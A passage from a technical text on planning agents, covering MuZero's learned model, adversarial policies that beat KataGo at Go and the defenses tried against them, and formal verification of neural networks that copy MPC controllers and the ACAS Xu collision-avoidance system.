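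To train, MuZero starts from a state in a recorded run and feeds g the actions that were actually taken, for five or ten steps in typical small experiments. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones and the predicted move probabilities with the search's visit shares. The value target is the sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The loss does not require a hidden state to match what the game looks like. EfficientZero, a later version covered in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds a term that trains g to predict the next hidden state.

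*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model is value equivalent. The researchers trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions actually earned.

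The model's predictions for MuZero's own behavior were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the five or ten steps covered in training. The model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that supplied its data. Jinke He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely MuZero was to choose it, and found that the error was larger for less likely sequences.

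Models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the policies that the same agents followed later, when they performed better. The effect was large in the pole and spacecraft tasks and weaker in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps. This matters for planning because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

To isolate the learned model's contribution, one experiment replaced the value network with random continuations simulated in the learned model. When the search also gave every action the same starting probability, it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When the search used MuZero's learned move probabilities, it did better than those probabilities alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. The gains were much smaller than those from a search with the true model.

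He et al. attribute this to the move probabilities, which steer the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In the pole task, the simulated sequences had smaller value errors with this guidance than without it. The guidance also makes it harder for the search to find a policy very different from the current one.

The complete MuZero agents, with their value networks, played substantially better with search than without it. The experiments suggest that the learned model accounts for only part of this improvement, but they cover small tasks and don't include variants such as EfficientZero that train the model differently.

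### Why search can fix errors or magnify them

Search fixes errors by replacing a guess about an action with the action's consequences. In the grid, a two-move search went the wrong way because its evaluator overrated the cell below the crate. A four-move search with the same evaluator reaches the goal along both routes, so it scores them correctly and goes up.

With an exact model and a discount factor γ below 1, even a search that stops short of the goal reduces the effect of evaluation errors. If the values are off by at most ε, looking d moves ahead lowers Singh and Yee's bound on regret from 2γε/(1 − γ) to 2γᵈε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, looking ten moves ahead instead of one cuts the bound by 61%. Go and chess programs don't discount the result of a game, so they don't get this reduction. In these games, search helps if it reaches the end of the game or if the evaluator judges later positions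 more accurately than earlier ones. When the model is learned, a deeper search also accumulates more of the model's errors.

Search magnifies errors because it picks the action with the highest score, and a score may be highest because it is too high. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each score is right on average, but the search picks the action with the largest error. The chance that all ten errors are below x is Φ(x/σ)¹⁰, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the search overestimates the action it picks by about 1.54σ on average. With 100 actions, the average overestimate is about 2.51σ.

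The ten actions are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by picking any of them. But if an eleventh action is better by σ and has an exact score, at least one of the ten outscores it with probability 1 − Φ(1)¹⁰ = 82%, in which case the agent loses σ. If the errors are larger for unfamiliar actions, as He and colleagues found for MuZero, choosing the highest-scoring action also favors the unfamiliar ones.

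Monte Carlo tree search reduces the effect of evaluation errors by averaging many simulations for each move, which partly cancels independent errors but not errors that the simulations share. If a Go evaluator misjudges a certain pattern of stones and every continuation contains that pattern, more simulations mostly return the same wrong value.

### Testing the hope that search is enough

Go is a hard test of whether search can make up for a flawed network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses AlphaZero-style training and search. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not access the network's weights.

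The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this attack completely. A second adversary, trained against KataGo with this rule, lured it into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
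|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

These figures are for the ring attack on KataGo without the passing rule. Each visit is one simulation in the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates could each be off by more than ten percentage points because they come from only 50 games.

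Human amateurs beat the adversary. Training it took about 14% of the computing time used to train KataGo. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. This fits the pattern of shared errors, because the search kept reaching positions with the ring still in place and the network kept scoring them as wins.

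More search lowered the adversary's win rate, and Wang and colleagues consider it a useful but insufficient defense. One of them, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits.

### Defenses and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. After further training against that network, the adversary won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

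*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each one. The first was to use later KataGo networks that had trained on more ring positions. The second was to repeat a cycle nine times, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

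| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
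| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds produced a version of KataGo that usually beat every earlier adversary. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, but the defense doesn't carry over to new versions of the same attack. Human players find the new rings only slightly different from the old ones and just as easy to handle. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the defended program's computing time, though its low win rate at 4,096 visits shows that search can block some attacks.

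The transformer result is evidence against convolutional networks being the cause. The remaining possible causes are training by self-play and deep learning in general. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about these experiments, KataGo's developer blamed a shortage of data. Rings can vary in size, connections and surroundings in an enormous number of ways, but they rarely come up in self-play. The network doesn't seem to apply what it learns from ordinary fights between groups to rings.

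The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. According to the developer, the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does, probably because the rule almost never matters in other games. Search fixes this mistake more easily than it fixes a misjudged ring because the mistake shows up within two or three moves.

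*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for a later design, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on human games. The original ring adversary played this network 720 times, from 24 openings that already contained a ring, and won 23.9% of the games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network, and the earlier defenses also looked good until someone trained new adversaries against them.

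### When rare failures matter

One reply to these results is that such positions almost never occur in ordinary play. As far as Wang and colleagues know, KataGo's many users had played and studied with it for years without finding the ring attack. The reply is reasonable for someone who uses KataGo to review their own games. If KataGo misjudged a ring in one ordinary game in 100,000, the flaw would hardly affect its results.

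The reply assumes that the agent's states keep coming from the same source and that a single failure is tolerable. An opponent who wants the agent to fail breaks the first assumption. If that opponent can produce the ring in every game, a position that used to occur once in 100,000 games now occurs in all of them, and the average over ordinary games doesn't help predict the result. The opponent may not need access to the program. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, also beat two other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

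Rare errors can still cause problems without an opponent, because a planner that maximises predicted value steers the agent towards states that its model overrates. Test runs in which another policy chooses the actions may contain few of these states. An engineer can check for this problem by comparing the value the search predicts for each plan it picks with the return the agent then gets. If the returns are consistently lower, the search is probably exploiting errors in its model or evaluator.

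## Proving a bound on the difference from the planner

No matter how many states an engineer tests, the surrogate may still be badly wrong in an untested one. For some planners, an engineer can instead prove a bound on the worst-case error, the largest difference between the surrogate's output and the planner's over a whole set of states. If the planner's guarantees hold despite errors up to that bound, they also hold for the surrogate.

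### What the proof needs

The argument has four premises:

1. The planner has an exact mathematical description, or a known limit on how fast its output changes as the state changes.
2. The states lie in a bounded set.
3. The network has an exact description that a solver can handle, or a known limit on how fast its output changes.
4. The planner still does its job if every action is off by up to a tolerance η, and the proved worst-case error is no larger than η.

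A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input.

| Premise | MPC controller | Chess engine with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Exact equations, or a smooth response over most states | The answer depends on how far the search got |
| States | Physical limits bound them | Finite, but far too many to check |
| Network | Often small | Up to hundreds of millions of parameters |
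| Tolerance | Engineers can design it in | None |

MPC fits the argument best when the system and the limits on its states and actions are linear and the cost is quadratic. The optimisation problem then has exactly one solution, and a known set of equations and inequalities identifies it. The state limits, such as keeping a voltage between 0 and 7, also bound the set that the proof has to cover.

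A chess engine with 50 milliseconds per move returns the best move it has found when time runs out. It may return a different move on a faster computer, so the position alone doesn't determine the answer. Limiting the number of positions searched instead of the time can make the engine repeatable, but an exact description of it must still include the whole search, which is far too large for a solver. The Lipschitz constant doesn't help either, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a certain win into a certain loss. The engine's score for one position therefore puts no useful limit on its score for a similar one.

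These premises are unnecessary in a small finite problem, where the learned approximator can be compared with the planner in every state. For a warehouse with 100,000 cells and a planner that takes one second per cell, the complete comparison takes about 28 hours. Chess has too many positions to check them all.

Chess also lacks a tolerance for approximation errors. Suppose someone proved that a network's scores were all within one percentage point of the engine's, and that the engine's scores were the true chances of winning. Each move could still reduce the chance of winning by two percentage points, so 40 moves could reduce it by up to 80. An MPC controller can keep a margin in reserve for errors of this kind, but a chess engine has no setting that makes its strategy safe against them.

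### Finding the largest error exactly

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

z = max(0, a)

This function has a kink at zero, so a solver for linear problems can't use it directly. But if the input a is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four linear constraints and one binary variable β describe the unit exactly:

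z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ uβ,  z ≤ a − l(1 − β),  β = 0 or 1

The variable β indicates whether the unit is on or off. If β is 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ a, which together with z ≥ a forces z = a. If β is 0, the third constraint becomes z ≤ 0, and z must be 0.

The planner's optimisation problem has a similar structure. At the best solution, each limit is either reached exactly and may change the solution, or not reached and has no effect on it. Another binary variable for each limit records which case applies.

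Suppose that a planner chooses a valve opening u to match a demand x between 0 and 2, but the valve opens only to 1. The planner minimises (u − x)² subject to u ≤ 1. The surrogate has a single ReLU unit and outputs x − max(0, x − 1.2). Two binary variables, one for the ReLU and one for the constraint, give four cases.

| Valve's limit | ReLU unit | Demand | Planner | Surrogate | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
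| Not reached | Off | 0 to 1 | x | x | 0 |
| Reached | Off | 1 to 1.2 | 1 | x | 0.2 |
| Reached | On | 1.2 to 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Not reached | On | Impossible | | | |

The worst-case error is 0.2. Each row covers every demand in its range, so no untested demand remains.

A problem that combines linear constraints with variables restricted to whole numbers is a *mixed-integer program*. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the planner and the network into one such program, which searches for the state where their actions differ most:

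γ = max over x of |π_plan(x) − π_net(x)|

Apart from rounding in the solver, this method is *sound* (it never certifies a false claim) and *complete* (it always proves or disproves the claim, given enough time).

Schwan and colleagues applied the method to a model of a power converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The state is a current and a voltage, and the action is the duty cycle, a setting between 0 and 1. They designed an MPC controller that withstands errors of up to 0.1 in the duty cycle, ran it on 5,000 sampled states, and trained a network with two layers of 50 units on the results.

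The solver found a worst-case error of 0.073. Since this is below 0.1, the network keeps the converter within its limits and brings it to a small region around the target, starting from any state for which the MPC problem has a solution. Inside that region, a simple linear controller can take over and bring the converter to the target.

Schwan and colleagues also trained a network of a different design to copy an MPC controller that had no built-in tolerance for error. The network's worst-case error was 0.24. That figure alone can't show whether the converter is stable, because there is no tolerance to compare it with. They established stability by analyzing the network and the converter together.

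A linear MPC controller also has an exact solved table, which gives a linear formula for the action in each region of states. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and limits, and the controller has to find the region containing the current state at every step. Schwan and colleagues cite a system with two state variables where replacing the table with a network cut memory from 518 to 17 kilobytes and the time per decision from 12.9 to 1.5 milliseconds.

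### Why exact proofs cover only small networks

Each ReLU unit doubles the number of on-off combinations, so the converter's 100-unit network has about 10³⁰, not counting those added by the planner's limits.

A solver avoids checking most combinations of the binary variables by first letting the variables take fractional values. The resulting problem is easy to solve, and its maximum is never smaller than the true maximum. If this upper bound for a group of combinations is lower than an error the solver has already found, the solver discards the whole group.

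No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that finding an input for which a ReLU network violates a given linear requirement is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is quick because it takes only one run of the network. But a fast general method for finding violations would also quickly solve many other problems, such as timetabling, for which nobody knows a fast method.

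The result applies to the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. Katz and colleagues' solver delays splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as possible. They tested it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft and report that it handled networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the solver can still take exponential time in the worst case.

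The solver can discard combinations faster when the bounds l and u for each unit are tighter. Take a unit whose input is 0 and whose true output is therefore also 0. A fractional β lets the output be as high as 1.2 with bounds of −2 and 3, and as high as 12 with bounds of −20 and 30. These errors grow from layer to layer, and the solver's optimistic values become too high for it to rule anything out.

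*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) compared eight ways of calculating the bounds. The loosest method passes a range of values through the network layer by layer, treating the units as if they were independent, and takes a fraction of a second. The tightest solves two small mixed-integer programs for every unit.

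They trained 100 networks of each of two shapes to copy an MPC controller for a four-state system. For each shape, the table shows how many of the 100 problems the solver finished within an hour.

| Problem | Network | Loosest bounds | Tightest bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | Six layers of 10 units | 67 | 73 |
| Worst-case error | One layer of 60 units | 19 | 25 |
| Where the system can go in four steps | Six layers of 10 units | 76 | 100 |
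| Where the system can go in four steps | One layer of 60 units | 100 | 100 |

Tighter bounds helped only a little with the worst-case error. The number solved rose from 67 to 73, but one of the methods in between solved 63. Among the deep networks that every method could handle, the average solving time fell from 1,238 to 885 seconds.

The gain was much larger for the four-step problem, which involves the network and the system but not the planner. Sosnin and Tsay therefore suggest that most of the difficulty in the worst-case error problem comes from the description of the MPC controller, which tighter bounds on the network don't simplify. If they are right, better tools for analyzing networks alone won't extend exact comparison to more complicated planners.

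The number of units is also a poor guide to difficulty. Both shapes have 60 units, but the solver finished about three times as many of the deep networks. Schwan and colleagues recommend deeper networks because they can represent more complicated functions with the same number of units.

### Covering the states with training points

Many MPC controllers are nonlinear and have no exact description of this kind. For these, Alsmeier and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly the outputs of the network and the planner can change as the state changes. If the two outputs are close at a training state, they are also close at nearby states.

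Let x be any state and x\* a training state at distance d from it. The network's error on the training states is at most e, and the Lipschitz constants of the planner and the network are L_plan and L_net. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two outputs is never more than the length of a detour through other outputs. A detour through the outputs at x\* gives

|π_plan(x) − π_net(x)| ≤ |π_plan(x) − π_plan(x\*)| + |π_plan(x\*) − π_net(x\*)| + |π_net(x\*) − π_net(x)|

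The first term on the right is at most L_plan · d, the second at most e and the third at most L_net · d. The error at x is therefore no more than the tolerance η if

d ≤ (η − e) / (L_plan + L_net)

The engineer calculates this radius first and then chooses training states so that no state is farther than the radius from the nearest one.

Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor. Its state consists of four concentrations, and the controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5 moles per liter. They chose a tolerance of 0.05, a tenth of that range, and allowed an error of 0.01 on the training states. With Lipschitz constants of 3.1531 for the planner and 3.5 for the network, the radius is

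(0.05 − 0.01) / (3.1531 + 3.5) = 0.0060

Covering the permitted states at this radius took 6,417,883 training points. At the controller's average speed, labeling them takes about 37 hours.

The network's constant of 3.5 was a design choice. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Whenever this product rose above 3.5 during training, the program scaled down all the weights. The final product was 3.4999, and the largest error on any training point was 0.0014, below the 0.01 allowed.

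In 100 simulated runs with 16,000 decisions, the network's largest error was 0.00086, which is 58 times smaller than the tolerance. The proof is conservative because it allows for the planner and the network changing as fast as possible, in opposite directions, between every pair of training points.

The network was about 35 times faster than the MPC, averaging 0.59 milliseconds per decision against 20.73. This reactor needs only one decision every 30 seconds, so the MPC was already fast enough. The speedup would matter more on a system that acts hundreds of times a second or has a much weaker processor.

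The computation time of this method depends on the number of state variables, while that of mixed-integer programming depends mainly on the number of units and limits. At the same spacing and extent, a system with eight state variables would need the square of 6.4 million training points, or about 4 × 10¹³. Labeling them at 20.73 milliseconds each would take 27,000 years on one processor. A grid in eight dimensions would also need closer spacing to leave no gaps.

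Functions that change quickly need a dense cover even in two dimensions. In a second example, Alsmeier and colleagues considered a drone that moves only up and down and has two state variables. With Lipschitz constants of 20 for the planner and 25 for the network, they needed 1.2 million points, although the tolerance was 5% of the thrust range.

### How far the coverage certificate holds

The certificate for the reactor depends on an unproven estimate of the planner's Lipschitz constant. Alsmeier and colleagues made tiny changes to the state at 10,000 points and measured how much the planner's action changed. The largest rate of change in a sample can be lower than the true maximum, but not higher. If the planner responds more sharply somewhere between the sampled points, the real error there may be larger than the certificate allows.

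In the reactor example, the network's error on the training points was 0.0014 instead of 0.01, so the bound of 0.05 still holds if the planner's true constant is as high as 4.59, which is 45% above the estimate. But we can't tell from the sample whether the true constant is below 4.59.

The proof also needs the nearby training point to lie in the same regular region as the state. Within such a region, the same limits restrict the planner's solution, and the planner's action changes smoothly. Covering the whole set with training points doesn't ensure this, because the regions can have any shape and some may be thin enough to fall between the points. Alsmeier and colleagues say their result depends on finding such a point for every state.

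They also estimated some of the other inputs, calculating the reactor's own Lipschitz constants numerically and using a grid to approximate the set of states from which the controller can always stay within its limits. The reasoning is a proof, but its conclusion for this reactor is only as reliable as the estimates it uses.

Schwan and colleagues' result for the converter doesn't depend on such sampled estimates, because the solver uses the planner's exact equations. Both results still assume that errors in the model of the physical system stay within the margin the controller allows for them.

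### Leaving a margin for the network's errors

An MPC controller can tolerate the network's errors by treating them as an external disturbance. If the next state changes by at most L_u for each unit of change in the action, an error of up to η in the action moves the next state by at most L_u · η. The controller then has to plan so that the system stays within its limits despite a disturbance of up to that size at every step.

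The effects of earlier pushes may also grow. If the system can multiply a deviation by up to L from one step to the next, then after n steps the deviation is at most

rₙ = L_u η (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The controller keeps the state it predicts for step n at least this far inside the limits. It also keeps every planned action at least η inside the range of permitted actions, so the network's approximation of that action can't leave the range.

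In the reactor, L is 1.11 and L_u is 0.05. An error of 0.05 in the feed moves the next concentrations by at most 0.0025, and Alsmeier and colleagues added 0.001 for other disturbances. After nine steps, the total deviation could reach about 0.05. The concentrations must stay between 0.05 and 0.45, so the controller has to keep the concentrations it predicts for the ninth step between about 0.10 and 0.40.

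A larger tolerance makes the network easier to certify but the planner more cautious. Doubling the tolerance to 0.10 would make the radius 2.25 times as large, so about 250,000 training points would be enough if the planner's Lipschitz constant stayed the same. But the range for the ninth step would shrink to between 0.135 and 0.365. The controller would lose reward by avoiding good states near the limits, and it would find no solution from some starting states.

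Long horizons make this worse when L is greater than 1. The drone's L is 1.05, and its controller plans 30 steps ahead. By step 29, the margin removes 31% of the permitted range of altitudes and 37% of the range of velocities. By step 46, it would remove the entire range of velocities, so no plan could satisfy the constraints. A short horizon avoids this, but the controller may then overlook later consequences.

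A second controller can slow this growth by continually pulling the system back toward the planned path, and the converter's MPC uses one. Alsmeier and colleagues note that such a controller keeps the margin from growing only if it makes deviations shrink, which must be proved separately.

Calculating a margin doesn't prove that the network stays within it. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate margins with the same kind of sum but, like Hertneck and colleagues, only estimate the probability that the network's errors stay below the tolerance throughout a run. Their stability guarantee is therefore probabilistic, although the part of the argument about the planner is proved.

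### Limits that training can't remove

Writers on this subject often cite the *universal approximation theorem*. It establishes that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and any tolerance above zero, some network matches the function to within that tolerance everywhere on the set. The theorem doesn't give a practical size for that network, show that training will find it, or bound the error of a particular trained network.

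Alsmeier and colleagues use the theorem to prove that some network can reach any desired accuracy on the training states. They state that this does not guarantee that training will succeed or that the network will be accurate on other states. Their certificate relies instead on measuring the trained network's error at all 6.4 million points.

The theorem also requires the planner's output to be continuous, but some planners' outputs jump. Suppose a robot is driving toward a crate. The planner outputs −1 to steer left if the robot is even slightly left of the crate's center and +1 to steer right if it is slightly right, so the output jumps by 2 at the center.

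As Yu and colleagues note, a network with continuous activation functions is itself a continuous function. Its output at the center is a single number c, and its outputs just to the left and right are almost the same. If c is 0, the network is wrong by about 1 on both sides. If c is anything else, it is wrong by more than 1 on at least one side. In general, when the planner's output jumps from a to b,

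|c − a| + |c − b| ≥ |a − b|

so at least one of the two errors is half the jump or more. A larger network or more training data can make the affected strip of states narrower but can't reduce the error within it. In this example, the compromise is also the worst possible action, because a robot that steers with 0 drives straight into the crate.

A continuous network therefore cannot meet a tolerance η if the planner's output jumps by more than 2η anywhere in the set. For the reactor's tolerance, a jump of more than 0.1 in the feed concentration would rule out a certificate. A random sample of states could easily miss such a jump, because comparing two nearby states reveals it only if they fall on opposite sides of it.

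Linear MPC controllers with a quadratic cost don't have this problem, because their single best action changes continuously with the state. Nonlinear controllers can have several locally best plans, such as passing the crate on the left or on the right. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that the planner chooses consistently among them as the state changes. A rule to pass on the left whenever possible would remove the jump at the crate, but robots that start on the right would take a longer route.

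Another solution is to have the network score "left" and "right" separately and take the higher score. The chosen action can then jump even though the scores are continuous. The network may still disagree with the planner very close to the center, but the wrong choice there is only slightly worse than the right one. The difference in steering is still as large as before, so an engineer who uses this design has to prove a bound on regret rather than on the difference in steering.

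### Comparing two networks

An engineer may want to make a certified network smaller or faster by *pruning* it, which removes connections, or by *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer digits. The old certificate doesn't cover the changed network, but the engineer can compare the new network with the old one without using the planner.

The triangle inequality then bounds the new network's difference from the planner. The converter's network is within 0.073 of its MPC, and the MPC tolerates errors of 0.1. Any compressed version that stays within 0.027 of the certified network is therefore within 0.1 of the MPC and has the same guarantee. This avoids having to describe the planner, the step that Sosnin and Tsay suspect takes the most computation in an exact comparison.

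Calculating each network's output range separately gives a loose bound on their difference. Suppose a unit in the original network multiplies an input between 0 and 10 by 1, and the compressed version multiplies it by 0.98. The separate ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.8, which would allow a difference of up to 10. But both units receive the same input, so the true difference is 0.02 times that input, or at most 0.2.

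Paulsen and colleagues based their verifier, *ReluDiff* (2020), on this observation. It matches each unit in one network with its counterpart in the other and bounds the difference between them, one layer at a time. If the final bound is too large, it splits the input set into smaller parts and repeats the calculation. For two identical networks, every difference is zero, whereas computing each network's range separately could not rule out a disagreement.

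*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes two later tools that build on this method. NeuroDiff uses closer approximations to avoid ReluDiff's overly loose bounds, and DiffRNN compares recurrent networks. These methods work best when the two networks have matching layers and similar weights, so they suit compressed copies better than networks trained independently.

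*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which networks can be equivalent over a set of inputs. They are *ε-equivalent* if their outputs never differ by more than ε, and *Top-1 equivalent* if they always give the highest score to the same option. An agent that outputs a steering force needs ε-equivalence, while one that picks from a list of actions needs Top-1 equivalence.

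Finding an input where the networks disagree is NP-complete for both ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence. By tracking differences between the networks, Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, was typically more than ten times faster than existing tools at checking ε-equivalence in eight of nine comparisons. Tracking differences gave no advantage for Top-1 equivalence, and they argue that no refinement of the technique would change this.

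The action gap helps explain why. A bound of ε on the differences guarantees the same choice only where the gap is more than 2ε, and any large set of states is likely to include some where two actions have almost equal scores. However small the differences are, they may reverse the order of those two actions, so a bound on the differences isn't enough to determine whether the choices always match.

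Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement, under which the second network must match the first's choice only where the first is confident. Their tool could prove more than four times as many claims of this kind as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The requirement is useful if the first network is unsure mainly in states where the choice matters little. It gives no protection in a state where one action is much better than the rest but the first network scores all the actions similarly, because the second network may then choose any of them.

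## Checking the agent and its environment together

A network that matches a faulty planner has the same faults, so an engineer may prefer to prove directly that the agent never reaches a forbidden state. Such a proof doesn't involve the planner, so it also works for policies learned by trial and error. But it needs a model of the environment, because the agent's next state depends on what its actions do.

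### One decision or a whole run

Marzari and colleagues divide verification methods into step-wise and multi-step ones. A step-wise check takes a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and asks whether any of the inputs produces an unsafe output. The rule that a robot must never select "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead is of this kind. The environment plays no part, so a general-purpose network verifier can do the check. A multi-step check takes a set of starting states X₀ and asks whether any run from them ever enters the unsafe set:

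for all s₀ in X₀ and all t ≥ 0, sₜ is not in S_unsafe

A policy can pass either check and fail the other. Suppose the rule for the grid is that the robot must never choose "down" in the bottom row, because that would take it over the edge. A network that sends the robot round the crate by the bottom row follows this rule at every step, but the robot may still slip and fall. Another network outputs "down" in the bottom left cell but always sends the robot along the top route from the start. It breaks the rule only in a cell the robot never reaches, so no run ends in a fall.

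Multi-step requirements can also include goals the agent must achieve. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Engineers write such requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Model checking* explores every possible run of a finite model. *Falsification*, like the fuzzing methods, looks for one run that breaks the requirement, but it can't show that no such run exists.

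### A collision-avoidance table becomes a network

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Every second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a score for each advisory in each state. A state consists of the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory.

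The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it had 120 million states and needed more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with a network of 600,000 parameters that needs 2.4 megabytes. The network was meant to save memory rather than time, and it took 0.32 milliseconds per decision, about 100 times as long as looking up the answer.

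Ordinary squared error worked poorly for training because the best two advisories often have similar scores. A network trained with it kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore gave a larger penalty to errors that could change the choice by making the best advisory look worse or another look better. This raised the figure to 90–94%. The best advisory changed in 2.07% of all the table's states, and at least part of the ranking of the five advisories changed in 37.94%.

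In 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each one is, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, compared with 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. The network also issued slightly fewer alerts. Julian and colleagues suggest that the network did better because its scores change smoothly between grid points, whereas the table rounds each state to the nearest one. They caution that the encounters were mostly near misses, so the reduction in alerts may not hold for ordinary traffic.

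### Proofs about single advisories

The developers later split the network into 45 smaller ones, each with 300 ReLU units. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude determine which network runs. *Reluplex* reports step-wise checks of ten properties on these networks.

The solver extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables and temporarily lets them violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only after correcting it five times. After the solver had split about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

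| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Holds for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
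| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

The failure in the last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks because the networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, even for distant intruders. The developers considered this acceptable and decided that the property was too strict.

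These proofs may also be unsound, because the solver used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitored the rounding errors, but *Reluplex* states that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

### Searching backwards from a collision

The first property in the table guarantees that the aircraft will turn when an intruder is straight ahead. It doesn't guarantee that the turn is early enough or in the right direction, or that the next advisory won't reverse it. To settle those questions, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyzes the 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

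The assumptions favor the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Every run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range. A run is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

The analysis rounds each state to a grid before the network receives it, which is called *quantisation*. (This is different from storing a network's weights with fewer digits.) All states in one grid cell then get the same advisory, so running the network once settles the whole cell. The method works for networks of any size or design because it never has to analyze their internal structure. The search then goes backwards in time:

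1. Divide all the collision states into cells, and record for each cell which advisory the aircraft was following.
2. Compute the exact set of states, one second earlier, from which that advisory leads into the cell.
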